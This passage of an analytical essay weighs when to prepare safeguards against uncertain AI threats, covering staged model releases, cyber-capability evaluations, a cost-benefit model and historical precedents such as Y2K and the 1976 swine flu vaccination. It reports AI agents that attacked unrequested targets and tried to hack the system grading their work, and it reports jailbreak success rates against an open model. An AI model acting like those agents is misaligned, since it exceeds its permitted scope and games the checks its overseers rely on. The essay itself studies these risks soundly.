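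Rehearsal shows who has to call whom, and which parts of a plan don't work. IBM reported in 2022 that data breaches cost an average of $3.26 million at organisations with a response team and a regularly tested plan, compared with $5.92 million at those with neither. Well-prepared organisations probably have better security overall, so the plans may explain only part of the difference. An exercise also achieves little if nobody acts on its findings. Britain rehearsed an influenza pandemic in 2016 and learned that its health and care services would struggle to cope, but it had not carried out many of the recommendations by the time Covid-19 arrived.

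AI companies also need such practice. In July 2026, models from OpenAI inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack.

### GPT-2 and the idea of staged release

All these measures take time to put in place. In a staged release, a developer provides that time by giving defenders a new capability before the public gets it. The best-known early example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI worried that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others and send spam, so it first released a version with 124 million parameters, then larger ones in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

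Outside researchers used the nine months of GPT-2's staged release to study how convincing the model's text was and how easily software could detect it. OpenAI said in November 2019 that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduates of Brown University had built their own version of the full model, using about $50,000 of computing.

Critics accused OpenAI of raising a false alarm to attract publicity. The machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton titled a blog post "OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues". The critics were largely right about the model, since its full release caused no noticeable wave of disinformation. But the public lost little from the nine-month delay, and OpenAI had described the release as an experiment.

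The bigger weakness was that defenders couldn't do much with the time. They could build detectors and warn people about fake text, but they couldn't make readers permanently immune to it. Software is different because a repaired flaw stays closed to everyone once users install the repair.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave about 50 organisations access instead of selling it generally. The partners in this programme, Project Glasswing, maintain software that many others rely on. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts the programme's computing credits at up to $100 million. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries in June, including providers of power, water and healthcare.

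The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model. Mythos Preview also exposed HAWK's weakness.

Repairs went more slowly in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and by 22 May it had these results for serious flaws:

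| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| The model's estimate of serious flaws | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Some reports went to maintainers without a human check, so not every row is a subset of the one above. Only 14% of the reported flaws had a patch, but this was an early count. Maintainers normally have 90 days, and Anthropic expected many more patches soon. However, some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up. The model had made flaws much easier to find, but checking and repairing them still took people's time. A longer head start is therefore much more useful if someone also funds the repairs.

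### How soon rivals matched it

Anthropic had estimated that another company would take six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking ability. Within a month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was close. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company in two of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview. An expert would need about 20 hours for the same attack, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

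The gap was wider than it appeared in this first comparison, because AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview. The version that Glasswing partners received succeeded in six of ten attempts, and AISI found that it could also solve a second simulation that no earlier model had solved. Epoch AI combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks and placed this version roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval from three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

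GPT-5.5 did not end the defenders' advantage, because OpenAI also restricted its model and gave the less guarded versions only to vetted users. The more important release for defenders came in late August, when the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3. Z.ai also staged its release, giving selected security partners access and delaying the weights by two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). An average serious flaw from Anthropic's scan took about two weeks to patch, so a delay of that length leaves no time to find the flaws or get users to install the fixes.

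Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, treat this as the arrival of the models that Glasswing was meant to prepare for. In their simulated tests at Anthropic, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places GLM-5.3 at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, before Mythos Preview. Both findings can be true, because a model can build complete attacks and still be worse at it than Mythos Preview. Either way, defenders had less than five months before anyone could download a model able to build complete attacks.

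### Whether the head start was worth it

According to Epoch AI, the number of serious flaws in the public records of 21 large organisations rose after the release of Mythos Preview, to 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But some of this increase may reflect greater spending on finding flaws. Older models were already good at finding them, and Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data. Its advantages were clearer in building attacks and raising fewer false alarms. Ordinary public models might therefore have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on using them.

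This weakens the case that defenders needed exclusive access to find flaws, but not the case for keeping the model from attackers. An attacker has to turn a flaw into a working attack, and Mythos Preview had improved most at doing that.

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (June 2026), Uren argued that open models were making the question of access irrelevant. That is a good objection to a restriction meant to last, but it matters less for a temporary one, whose designers expect rivals to catch up.

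Warnings have also been called false alarms again. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026), who writes about open models, revisits an earlier claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had been open from April. Lambert had pointed out that little seemed to change in the month after GLM-5.3's release. A run of serious flaws in widely used software followed, which some called "Black October". Lambert still largely stands by the claim but is now nervous about it.

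GLM-5.3 is an imperfect test of that claim because Glasswing partners had been repairing their software for almost five months by the time its weights were public. An open release in April would have reached attackers before any of those repairs were made.

### The August 2026 letter

On 27 August, more than 100 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Visa and Citigroup, published *A call for collective action on cyber defense* on OpenAI's website. They warned of "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses" and expected AI-enabled attacks to become far more widespread within months. Nine days earlier, US agencies had warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against a type of industrial controller found in water systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026).

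Most of the letter's advice does not depend on knowing what the threat will be. It tells organisations to repair their worst weaknesses, give each user and program as little access as possible, and add other protections around systems they can't patch. It asks security companies to test their products against the best AI models, and governments to pay for protecting essential services that lack staff or money. It also asks AI companies to give defenders access, funding and practical help.

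Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) points out that the letter's signatories made no commitments and specified no deadlines or investments. A signatory could therefore do nothing without breaking a promise. The letter has at most one of the five parts that a developer's promise needs, a description of the safeguards. It suggests measuring progress by how many organisations have protection and how fast they contain attacks, but sets no target for either.

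John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo told SiliconANGLE that the technical warning was sound but the optimism was not, because repairs in critical infrastructure are "glacial". A plant has to schedule a shutdown, and a machine that fails to restart can be very expensive. Gallagher also compared an AI company that issues such warnings while releasing stronger models to "an arsonist selling fire extinguishers". Many signatories do sell security products, which is a reason to ask them for money and deadlines but doesn't make the advice wrong.

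### The case for societal adaptation

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) argues that societies should reduce the harm a capability does once it has spread, as well as controlling which models exist and who can use them. Such control gets harder as more developers learn to build the models, and it blocks good uses along with bad ones. Societies can also make harmful use less likely, defend against it when it happens, and limit the damage afterwards. With cyberattacks, for example, police can deter attackers, engineers can patch software, and hospitals can practise working without computers.

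Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a three-step cycle: identifying and assessing a risk, looking for possible responses, and putting the best ones in place and measuring whether they work. They define resilience as society's capacity to carry out this cycle. Project Glasswing got through the first two steps quickly but slowed at the third, when maintainers had too few people to make the repairs.

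The adaptation cycle starts with identifying a risk, so adaptation is only partly independent of the threat. Capacity such as laboratories, skilled staff and ways to share warnings carries over from one threat to the next. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes measuring that capacity in advance. It also notes a tension between preserving existing systems and changing them. A utility that restores its old network after every attack is resilient in one sense, but may be better off replacing the network.

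There is little evidence so far that societies can do this well for AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current efforts "uneven and largely untested".

### Whether general defences are too thin

Sceptics object that a measure designed to help a little against everything will fail against the worst threats, which are the main reason to prepare. They are right when a threat is severe enough to overwhelm all such measures combined, as a simple model of an epidemic shows. Suppose that masks, cleaner air and early isolation of the sick each cut transmission by 40%, independently of one another, for a combined cut of 78%. If each infected person would otherwise infect four others, the number falls to about 0.9 and the outbreak shrinks, but if each would infect six, it falls only to 1.3 and the outbreak grows.

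Even then, the measures give people more time to respond. If five days pass between one infection and the next, new cases per round of infection would grow from 100 to a million in about 26 days without the measures and in nearly six months with them. That would be enough time to make many more respirators and learn which treatments work. It probably wouldn't be enough for a vaccine, since the first Covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months to go from a published genome to US authorisation.

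In computing, a defence that stops one generation of models can fail against the next. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security controls than earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt to break in. The next two models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded on every completed run. AISI had switched off the models' own safeguards, so the result applies most directly to stolen models and to future open-weight models of similar ability.

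The objection is therefore correct that general defences are not enough on their own. When someone can describe a severe threat, a defence designed for it will usually work better, as a vaccine works better than a mask. But nobody can yet design a defence for a threat that hasn't been specified, so the realistic choice is between a weak general defence and none. The objection is also weaker when applied to recovery measures. A hospital that can treat patients without its computers can do so without having stopped the attack or knowing whether a person or an AI model carried it out.

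## When a safeguard is worth paying for in advance

Even a good defence can cost more than it is worth, but waiting can also lead to serious losses. We can use a little algebra to compare the cost of the defence with the losses from waiting.

### A simple model

A government is deciding whether to build a safeguard this year or wait for an alarm. The model has six quantities:

- *C* is the cost of building now.
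- *K* is the cost of building in a hurry after an alarm.
- *H* is the harm if no alarm comes in time.
- *p* is the chance that the capability arrives.
- *d* is the chance of a timely alarm if it does.
- *f* is the chance that a safeguard built now fits the threat.

If the government waits and the capability arrives, it pays *K* with probability *d* and suffers *H* with probability 1 − *d*. An arrival therefore costs it *dK* + (1 − *d*)*H* on average. A safeguard built now avoids this cost only if the capability arrives and the safeguard fits, so building now pays when

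*C* < *p* × *f* × [*dK* + (1 − *d*)*H*].

Let *C* be 10, *K* 20 and *H* 1,000, in millions of dollars. If the alarm comes in time 80% of the time, an arrival costs a government that waited 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 216 on average. A safeguard that is certain to fit is then worth building if the chance of arrival is above 10 ÷ 216, or about 4.6%. Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Chance of a timely alarm | Chance that the safeguard fits | Build now if the chance of arrival is above |
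|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100% | 4.6% |
| 80% | 30% | 15% |
| 99% | 100% | 34% |
| 99% | 30% | Never worthwhile |

In the last row, building the safeguard now costs 10 but saves only 8.9 on average, even if the capability is certain to arrive.

If the safeguard takes longer to build than the lead time, *d* is zero however good the tests are. The threshold then falls to 1% for a safeguard that is certain to fit, and to 3.3% for one with a 30% chance of fitting.

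Better warning can substitute for building a safeguard early, especially when nobody knows what to build. If the capability has a 10% chance of arriving and the alarm has an 80% chance of being timely, waiting costs 21.6 on average. Raising the chance of a timely alarm to 99% would cut that to about 3. If the safeguard were certain to fit, a government could build it early for 10, so the better alarm would save only 7. If the safeguard had just a 30% chance of fitting, the government would do better to wait even with the original alarm, and the better alarm would save it 18.6. But without known error rates for tripwire evaluations, it would be hard to tell whether a new test had made the alarm that reliable.

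In the model, a general defence can also be worth building when no specialised one is. Suppose there are five unrelated threats, each with a 3% chance of arriving and the same costs as before. A safeguard that stops only one of them saves 6.5 on average, less than the 10 it costs. A general defence with a 40% chance of working against each threat saves about 13, so it is worth building.

### What the model leaves out

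In the model, a safeguard either works completely or fails completely, and one built in a hurry always works. The model leaves out upkeep, side benefits, any damage the safeguard does, and false alarms, which would make a government that waits pay *K* unnecessarily. If there were a 10% chance of a false alarm when no capability arrived, the first threshold in the table would fall from 4.6% to 3.7%.

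The most serious omission may be that the company building a safeguard pays all of *C*, while strangers suffer most of *H*. If the company expected to bear only 5% of the harm, it would build the safeguard only if the chance of the capability arriving were above 38%. Between 4.6% and 38%, society would want the safeguard but the company would prefer to wait, even if they agreed on every probability.

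The model also offers only two choices, when a government could do part of the work now or decide again next year.

### The value of learning first

In the 1970s, economists worked out the value of keeping such choices open. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a wilderness when nobody knows how much people will later value it. Planners who preserve it now can still develop it next year, but they can't restore it after developing it. If they expect to learn more, preserving it has extra value, even if they don't mind taking risks.

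Henry (1974) reached a similar result in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, using the example of a ring road that would destroy public forests around Paris. A planner who replaces each uncertain quantity with its average will make irreversible choices too often.

The OECD defines "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if there is something left to learn. The same argument can favour postponing a safeguard, because money spent on specialised equipment often can't be recovered. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, concluded that investors should commit money only when the cost of deferring a project exceeds the expected value of the information they would gain by waiting. Option value therefore favours whichever step is easier to undo, even when that step is less cautious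 about the threat.

*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails if people are very reluctant to accept less now in return for more later.

Often the best first step is a small one, such as a study of whether a safeguard would fit the capability. In the model, a safeguard with a 30% chance of fitting isn't worth building if the capability has a 10% chance of arriving and the alarm works 80% of the time, because the safeguard costs 10 and saves 6.5 on average. But if a study costing 1 would show whether the safeguard fits, the government could do the study first and build only if it does. It would then have a 30% chance of spending 10 to save 21.6, for an average gain of about 2.5 after paying for the study. The gain would be smaller if the study took several years, because the capability might arrive first.

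### Deciding without probabilities

All these calculations need a value for *p*, and for an unobserved capability there may be no good way to estimate it. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed a rule in 1951 that doesn't use probabilities, called minimax regret. Regret is the difference between what a choice costs and what the best choice would have cost, given what happened. The rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. For a safeguard that is certain to fit, the regrets are:

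| What happens | Regret if built now | Regret if not |
|---|---|---|
| The capability never arrives | 10 | 0 |
| It arrives after a timely alarm | 0 | 10 |
| It arrives without a timely alarm | 0 | 990 |

The largest regret is 10 for building and 990 for waiting, so the rule favours building, even if the chance of arrival is one in a billion. A government that applied the rule separately to a hundred imaginary threats would spend 1,000 on safeguards, as much as the harm from any one threat. Minimax regret is useful for comparing threats that people already have some reason to take seriously, but not for identifying those threats.

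Stronger versions of the precautionary principle have the same difficulty. Under the weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, where damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Few people would disagree, but this gives little help in deciding which measures are cost-effective. Stronger versions require anyone who proposes a risky activity to show first that it is safe. Anthropic applied a similar rule to Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

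Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, objects that precautions carry risks too, so a strong version of the precautionary principle would forbid every option, including the precautions themselves. For example, a regulator that delays a new drug protects some patients from side effects but leaves others without treatment, so the principle would count against both approving the drug and delaying it.

Sunstein's objection to the strong versions is correct. Precaution is still useful, but the safeguard's own risks must be added to its cost. If a safeguard that costs 10 also has a 1% chance of causing 500 in damage, its expected cost is 15, and the first threshold in the table rises from 4.6% to 6.9%.

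Expected costs also cause problems when a tiny probability is multiplied by a vast harm. If there is no chance of a timely alarm, a one-in-a-trillion chance of a harm of 20 trillion units justifies spending up to 20 units. Anyone who can imagine a large enough disaster can therefore justify almost any expense. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger persuades a victim to hand over a wallet by promising an enormous reward.

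Ignoring probabilities below some limit can make a large risk look negligible if someone divides it into enough small ones. It is better to ask how someone estimated the probability. The argument for a one-in-a-trillion risk usually has a far greater than one-in-a-trillion chance of containing a mistake, and the safeguard might also have a tiny chance of causing a disaster. The case for a safeguard is therefore weak if it depends on odds that small. The thresholds in the model are mostly a few percent or more, where people can at least argue about evidence.

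### The recombinant DNA rules

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to combine DNA from different species without knowing how likely this was to cause harm. Grace (2015) recounts in *The Asilomar Conference* that Paul Berg's group at Stanford had joined DNA from a cancer-causing monkey virus to DNA from *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. The next step was to put the result into living *E. coli*, but Berg decided not to go ahead after another scientist raised concerns.

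In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to stop some kinds of experiment, and they did. The following February, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with rules that, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, matched the strictness of containment to the estimated risk. The US National Institutes of Health issued its own version in June 1976 as a condition of funding. For the riskiest work, it required laboratories like the one described in Time's *Doomsday*, a sealed trailer with airlocks, showers and cabinets that researchers could reach into only through attached gloves.

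The feared dangers did not appear. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served on the committee overseeing the rules, estimated that the rules had delayed research by two or three years at most. He gave this estimate in the foreword to a memoir by Fredrickson, the NIH's director at the time. We have no money figure to put into the model, but we can still use it to work out what the scientists would have had to believe to justify the rules. A released germ could spread before anyone noticed it, so *d* was close to zero. If they saw a 1% chance of a dangerous organism and a 50% chance that containment would stop it, the rules were worthwhile as long as the organism would do more than 200 times as much harm as the delay. A severe pandemic could be that bad, though delaying new medicines also leads to deaths.

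It is uncertain how well containment would have worked. Grace concludes that it would have helped somewhat, but some bacteria that scientists had weakened for safety were hardier than they believed. Regardless of the threat, the rules were useful because they taught basic laboratory safety to researchers from other fields, who had been handling microbes with little training.

The larger mistake was to make the NIH's recombinant DNA rules hard to change. Fredrickson, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, admitted that within six months they clearly needed revision. The molecular biologists who wrote them had not consulted enough experts on infection, who knew how unlikely the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was to cause an epidemic. The NIH had promised frequent revisions but set no procedure for them, and the rules hardly changed for two and a half years.

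The restrictions also made the risk harder to measure, and opponents sued to block an experiment designed to measure it. A pause has option value only if people can learn during it. The revised rules of January 1979 exempted many experiments that scientists had come to consider harmless and allowed for further changes, including eventually abolishing the rules.

### The swine flu vaccination of 1976

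US health officials had much less time to learn in February 1976, when a new strain of influenza appeared at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. It resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic and had spread to more than 200 recruits. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) is an insiders' account of what followed. David Sencer ran the Center for Disease Control (CDC), which proposed vaccinating the whole population.

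The CDC argued in its memo that the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". It presented four options, from leaving the matter to the market to a programme run entirely by the federal government. An advisory committee had already recommended mass vaccination, though one member wanted only to stockpile the vaccine for now.

Drug companies had a practical reason to hurry. They grew vaccine in fertilised eggs, had just finished the next season's supply, and would normally have slaughtered the roosters. Restarting production would then have taken several months. Keeping the roosters alive was a cheap way to preserve the option of making the vaccine sooner, but it couldn't replace the decision to make it.

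Congress approved $137 million, and the programme vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks. Officials stopped it on 16 December after finding cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. According to *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza*, nobody found the virus outside Fort Dix, and early figures suggested that the syndrome was about seven times as common among vaccinated people. *Vaccine Hesitancy* puts the increase at one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 450 in all.

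Making the vaccine was a reasonable bet. The influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had each killed roughly 100,000 Americans. If there was a 2% chance of another like them, and vaccinating everyone would have halved the deaths, the programme would have saved 1,000 lives on average, at a cost of $137,000 per life, or less than $500,000 in 2006 money.

Giving the vaccine to healthy people was a separate decision that carried its own risk. At the rate later observed, vaccinating all of the roughly 215 million Americans would have caused about 2,000 cases of the syndrome. If one in 20 patients died, there would be about 100 deaths, which equals the number of lives the vaccine would be expected to save if the chance of a pandemic were 0.2%.

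By October that chance had probably fallen a long way. If it was 2% in February, and a spreading virus would have been noticed within eight months 90% of the time, eight months with no sign of spread would have lowered it to about 0.2%. When vaccination began, officials did not know about the extra cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, but they could have expected that a vaccine given to so many people might have rare side effects that trials had missed.

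On these rough numbers, the member who wanted a stockpile had the better plan. Officials feared that influenza would spread faster than they could vaccinate people, and the programme's pace supports that fear, since it reached only about a fifth of the population in ten weeks. A stockpile would have worked best with clinics ready to open at the first new outbreak. Sencer and Millar still defend the decision to put protection first, though they accept that it is open to serious question. They also say that making the programme a presidential initiative made it harder to change or stop.

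### The year 2000 repairs

Before 2000, many computer systems stored years as two digits, so they could read 2000 as 1900. Programmers preparing for the change knew exactly when this would become a problem, but nobody knew how much damage it would do.

*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, puts US spending on the Y2K problem at about $100 billion. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) gives a worldwide range of $300 billion to $500 billion, though the evidence for it is weak. January 1, 2000 passed with only minor disruption.

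The Senate committee judged the spending necessary, but the economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K scare* (2004) that most of the money was wasted. He thought most organisations should have waited for systems to fail and then repaired them, an approach called "fix on failure". He made an exception for essential systems.

Fix on failure works if someone will notice the fault quickly and can repair it cheaply. In the model, *d* is then close to one and *K* is small. A bus ticket machine that prints the wrong date meets both conditions. They did not both hold for the computer system that nine British hospitals used for pregnancy tests, which miscalculated women's ages from January 2000. More than 150 women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome, and nobody discovered the error until a health visitor noticed that an unusual number of babies had the syndrome.

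Thomas, who led an international consulting business on the problem, lists serious faults that engineers found in advance. When a Swedish nuclear plant set its clocks forward, the reactor's computers failed to recognise the date and shut the reactor down. Engineers also found that Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired.

Most Y2K checks found no faults. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that 83 used dates and about three had faults. If all the checks cost the same, testing every controller was worthwhile only if an undetected fault would cost more than about 280 times as much as a check. That is plausible in a food factory, where a fault can stop a production line, but not for office equipment. Quiggin, in *Y2K*, recalls serving on the board of a government organisation that was advised to check even its microwave ovens.

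Better information would have saved money. In early 1999 analysts expected 2% to 3% of the chips built into equipment to fail. By the last quarter the forecast had fallen to 0.001%, but organisations had already done most of the work. Some of the spending had other benefits. Many organisations discovered that they had no accurate list of their computer systems, and they would need one for almost any later repair, including a change of encryption.

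### Telling success from needlessness

Both sides of the Y2K debate claimed that the quiet New Year had proved them right. In *The last word on Y2K*, the economist Arthur (2000) made fun of the problem with a story in which the town of Hamelin hires rat preventers for the year 1000. No rats appear, and the town's leaders complain about the cost.

If a safeguard is in place and no disaster happens, that is only weak evidence that the threat was imaginary. Someone might think a threat is equally likely to be real or imaginary, and build a safeguard that would stop a real one 90% of the time. If nothing happens, the chance that the threat was real falls only from 50% to 47%. If nobody had prepared, and a real threat would have caused a disaster 90% of the time, the same outcome would lower it to 9%. Most of the useful evidence therefore comes from places where people didn't prepare.

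The evidence is clear for swine flu. About four-fifths of Americans and nearly everyone abroad went without the vaccine, and the virus still didn't spread, so the vaccine can't be what prevented a pandemic. For recombinant DNA, the evidence came later, when scientists relaxed the rules in stages and did far more experiments without the harm they had feared. Neither comparison shows that the original decision was foolish, since a harm with a 2% chance usually doesn't happen.

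The comparison is harder for the year 2000. Quiggin points out that Italy, Eastern Europe and small businesses did much less and had few serious problems. But Italy still spent about $97 per telephone line in 1999, compared with $195 in the United States, according to figures that Thomas quotes. Countries that started late could also use tools that others had already paid for and equipment that suppliers had already corrected. If such help cut the chance of disaster in an unprepared country from 90% to 50%, a quiet outcome there would lower the chance that the threat was real only to 33%. Quiggin replies that if borrowing other countries' work was so effective, Australia should have done the same. That is a good argument for one country to wait, but it doesn't hold if every country waits.

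Estimates of the waste depend on the same comparison. Chris Barton reported in the *New Zealand Herald* that the research company IDC put worldwide overspending on Y2K at $70 billion, about a fifth of its estimate of total costs. The chairman of New Zealand's Y2K readiness commission objected that IDC had used countries such as Russia and Vietnam for comparison, which depended less on computers.

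Early failures also provide evidence. Consultants expected about 35% of the problems to appear during 1999, and Quiggin argues that since no critical system was reported to have failed that year, the best estimate for 2000 was also zero. This is too confident. Even with no failures in 1999, the expected number for that year could still have been as high as three by the usual statistical standard, which would imply five or six more critical failures to come. Many systems had also been repaired by then. The lack of reported failures in 1999 was good evidence against a general collapse, but not against a few serious failures.

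Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000) reports that Stephen Horn, who chaired a congressional committee on the Y2K problem, defended the spending by arguing that boards of directors would not have let private companies waste hundreds of millions of dollars. But directors also feared lawsuits. Quiggin observes that a manager who recommended fixing systems only after they failed would gain little by being right and could take the blame for any breakdown, while one who overspent could always say that the repairs had worked.

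This bias can also discourage precautions. After the 1976 swine flu programme, the new health secretary dismissed Sencer as director of the CDC. The vaccination had visibly hurt people, whereas an unnecessary software repair mostly cost money. Officials who remember the programme may therefore be too slow to use a precaution that could injure someone, even if they would readily approve one that is only expensive.

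The most direct evidence of whether a safeguard is needed comes from running an unprotected system under the conditions people fear. In 1997, Chrysler tested one of its car plants for the Y2K bug by setting the clocks forward, and the security system stopped anyone from entering or leaving. An AI developer can similarly let testers attack an isolated model with its safeguards on and then off. The difference in results shows how much the safeguards block, but not whether anyone outside the test would have tried the attack.

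## Is preparing for unspecified AI threats essential or wasteful?

Testing a system with its safeguards off works only for dangers that someone can stage. When nobody can describe the danger, people have to decide whether to prepare on more general grounds. The argument that preparation is essential has four premises:

1. Severe capabilities may arrive faster than anyone can build safeguards against them.
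2. Some of the harm would be irreversible.
3. Safeguards chosen now will fit the eventual threat well enough to be useful.
4. These safeguards cost less than the loss we can expect them to prevent.

If the first two premises are true, waiting for a threat to appear is dangerous. But those two premises don't justify any particular safeguard, because an expensive measure that doesn't fit the threat would leave people poorer and no safer. The third and fourth premises have to hold for each safeguard separately, so the argument can succeed for hospital backups and fail for a ban on open-weight models.

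### Does slow adoption give enough warning?

The best-known objection to the first premise comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute by Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet. New methods must become products, people must start using them, and organisations must then rearrange their work around them. A laboratory breakthrough speeds up only the first stage. Electric power took nearly 40 years to raise productivity noticeably, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings to benefit from it. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

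People adopt AI most slowly where its mistakes would do the most harm. One tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but then missed two thirds of the cases in real hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor think such failures, and the regulation that follows them, will keep AI from spreading quickly into dangerous uses. They expect AI's main effects to take decades, which would give people time to notice problems and respond.

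*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) clarifies that the normal-technology thesis doesn't depend on AI progress stalling. It argues that harm comes from deploying AI, not from developing it, so even a major breakthrough shouldn't change anyone's mind about the thesis. In the newest version of the position, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but still think that human and organisational change will set the pace. They also tested whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers the agents wrote.

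Most of this evidence concerns careful organisations, which have good reasons to wait until a tool is reliable. Attackers can use an unreliable tool, and some harm doesn't require anyone to adopt a product. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes how the OpenAI agents involved in the Hugging Face incident attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their work. Amodei worries that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That forecast is speculative. But the incident is good evidence against one of the essay's assumptions, that a system would have to prove itself on minor tasks before anyone gave it access to important ones, because these agents didn't wait for anyone to give them access.

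Slow adoption also delays defences. A hospital that takes ten years to adopt a new AI tool may take just as long to replace its vulnerable equipment. Average adoption rates are therefore a poor guide to how much time there is to prepare. That depends on how quickly the fastest attackers move compared with the slowest essential services.

*AI Is Not Normal Technology* makes the more basic objection that gradual effects would not show that AI is like earlier technologies. Its author still thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct, because strong defences are more urgent if the technology is abnormal.

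The first premise is convincing for harms that a few attackers or a developer's own systems could cause. It is much weaker for harms that arise only when millions of people use AI, such as widespread job losses, because these should be visible for years before they reach their full size.

### Irreversible harm and irreversible precautions

People recover from most technological accidents and learn from them. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market collapse in which automated trading may have played a part, regulators introduced new curbs on trading. Narayanan and Kapoor want societies to get better at this kind of recovery.

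They also call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intentions, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. Their example is YR4, an asteroid that in early 2025 seemed to have a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements settled the question. By contrast, more observation would do little to settle the chance of a nuclear war, because that depends on decisions nobody has made yet. When a risk is speculative, learning more is usually the best first step.

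The asteroid was unusually easy to study, however, because astronomers could measure its path years before any impact without increasing the danger. With AI, the decisive evidence may come only from a model that is already dangerous. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, warned that firm answers about AI and weapons might be impossible until such models exist.

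A loss of political power can be as hard to reverse as a pandemic. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that a small group could use moderately advanced AI to take control of a country or an AI company. More capable AI might arrive later, but the same group would control it, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power.

Precautions can be irreversible too. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, their term for rules that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences to build it or bans on open-weight models. Such rules could leave a few companies in control of the technology. If thousands of products then relied on the same model, one flaw would affect them all, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Karnofsky adds that even giving an agency the power to regulate is hard to undo, since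 taking that power away may require another political battle.

So the second premise supports preparing early, but mainly with measures that people can change later. A hospital can cancel its emergency drills next year if they prove useless, but a government that has given three companies control of frontier AI may find it much harder to change course.

### Will today's safeguards fit?

Even people who want early preparation have doubts about the third premise. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a century of intellectual progress compressed into the decade from 1925 to 1935, and they concede that someone in 1925 who tried hard to predict the results would have missed many of the most important ones. They also accept that their own list of future challenges, which runs from digital minds to the ownership of other star systems, may leave out most of the technologies that will matter.

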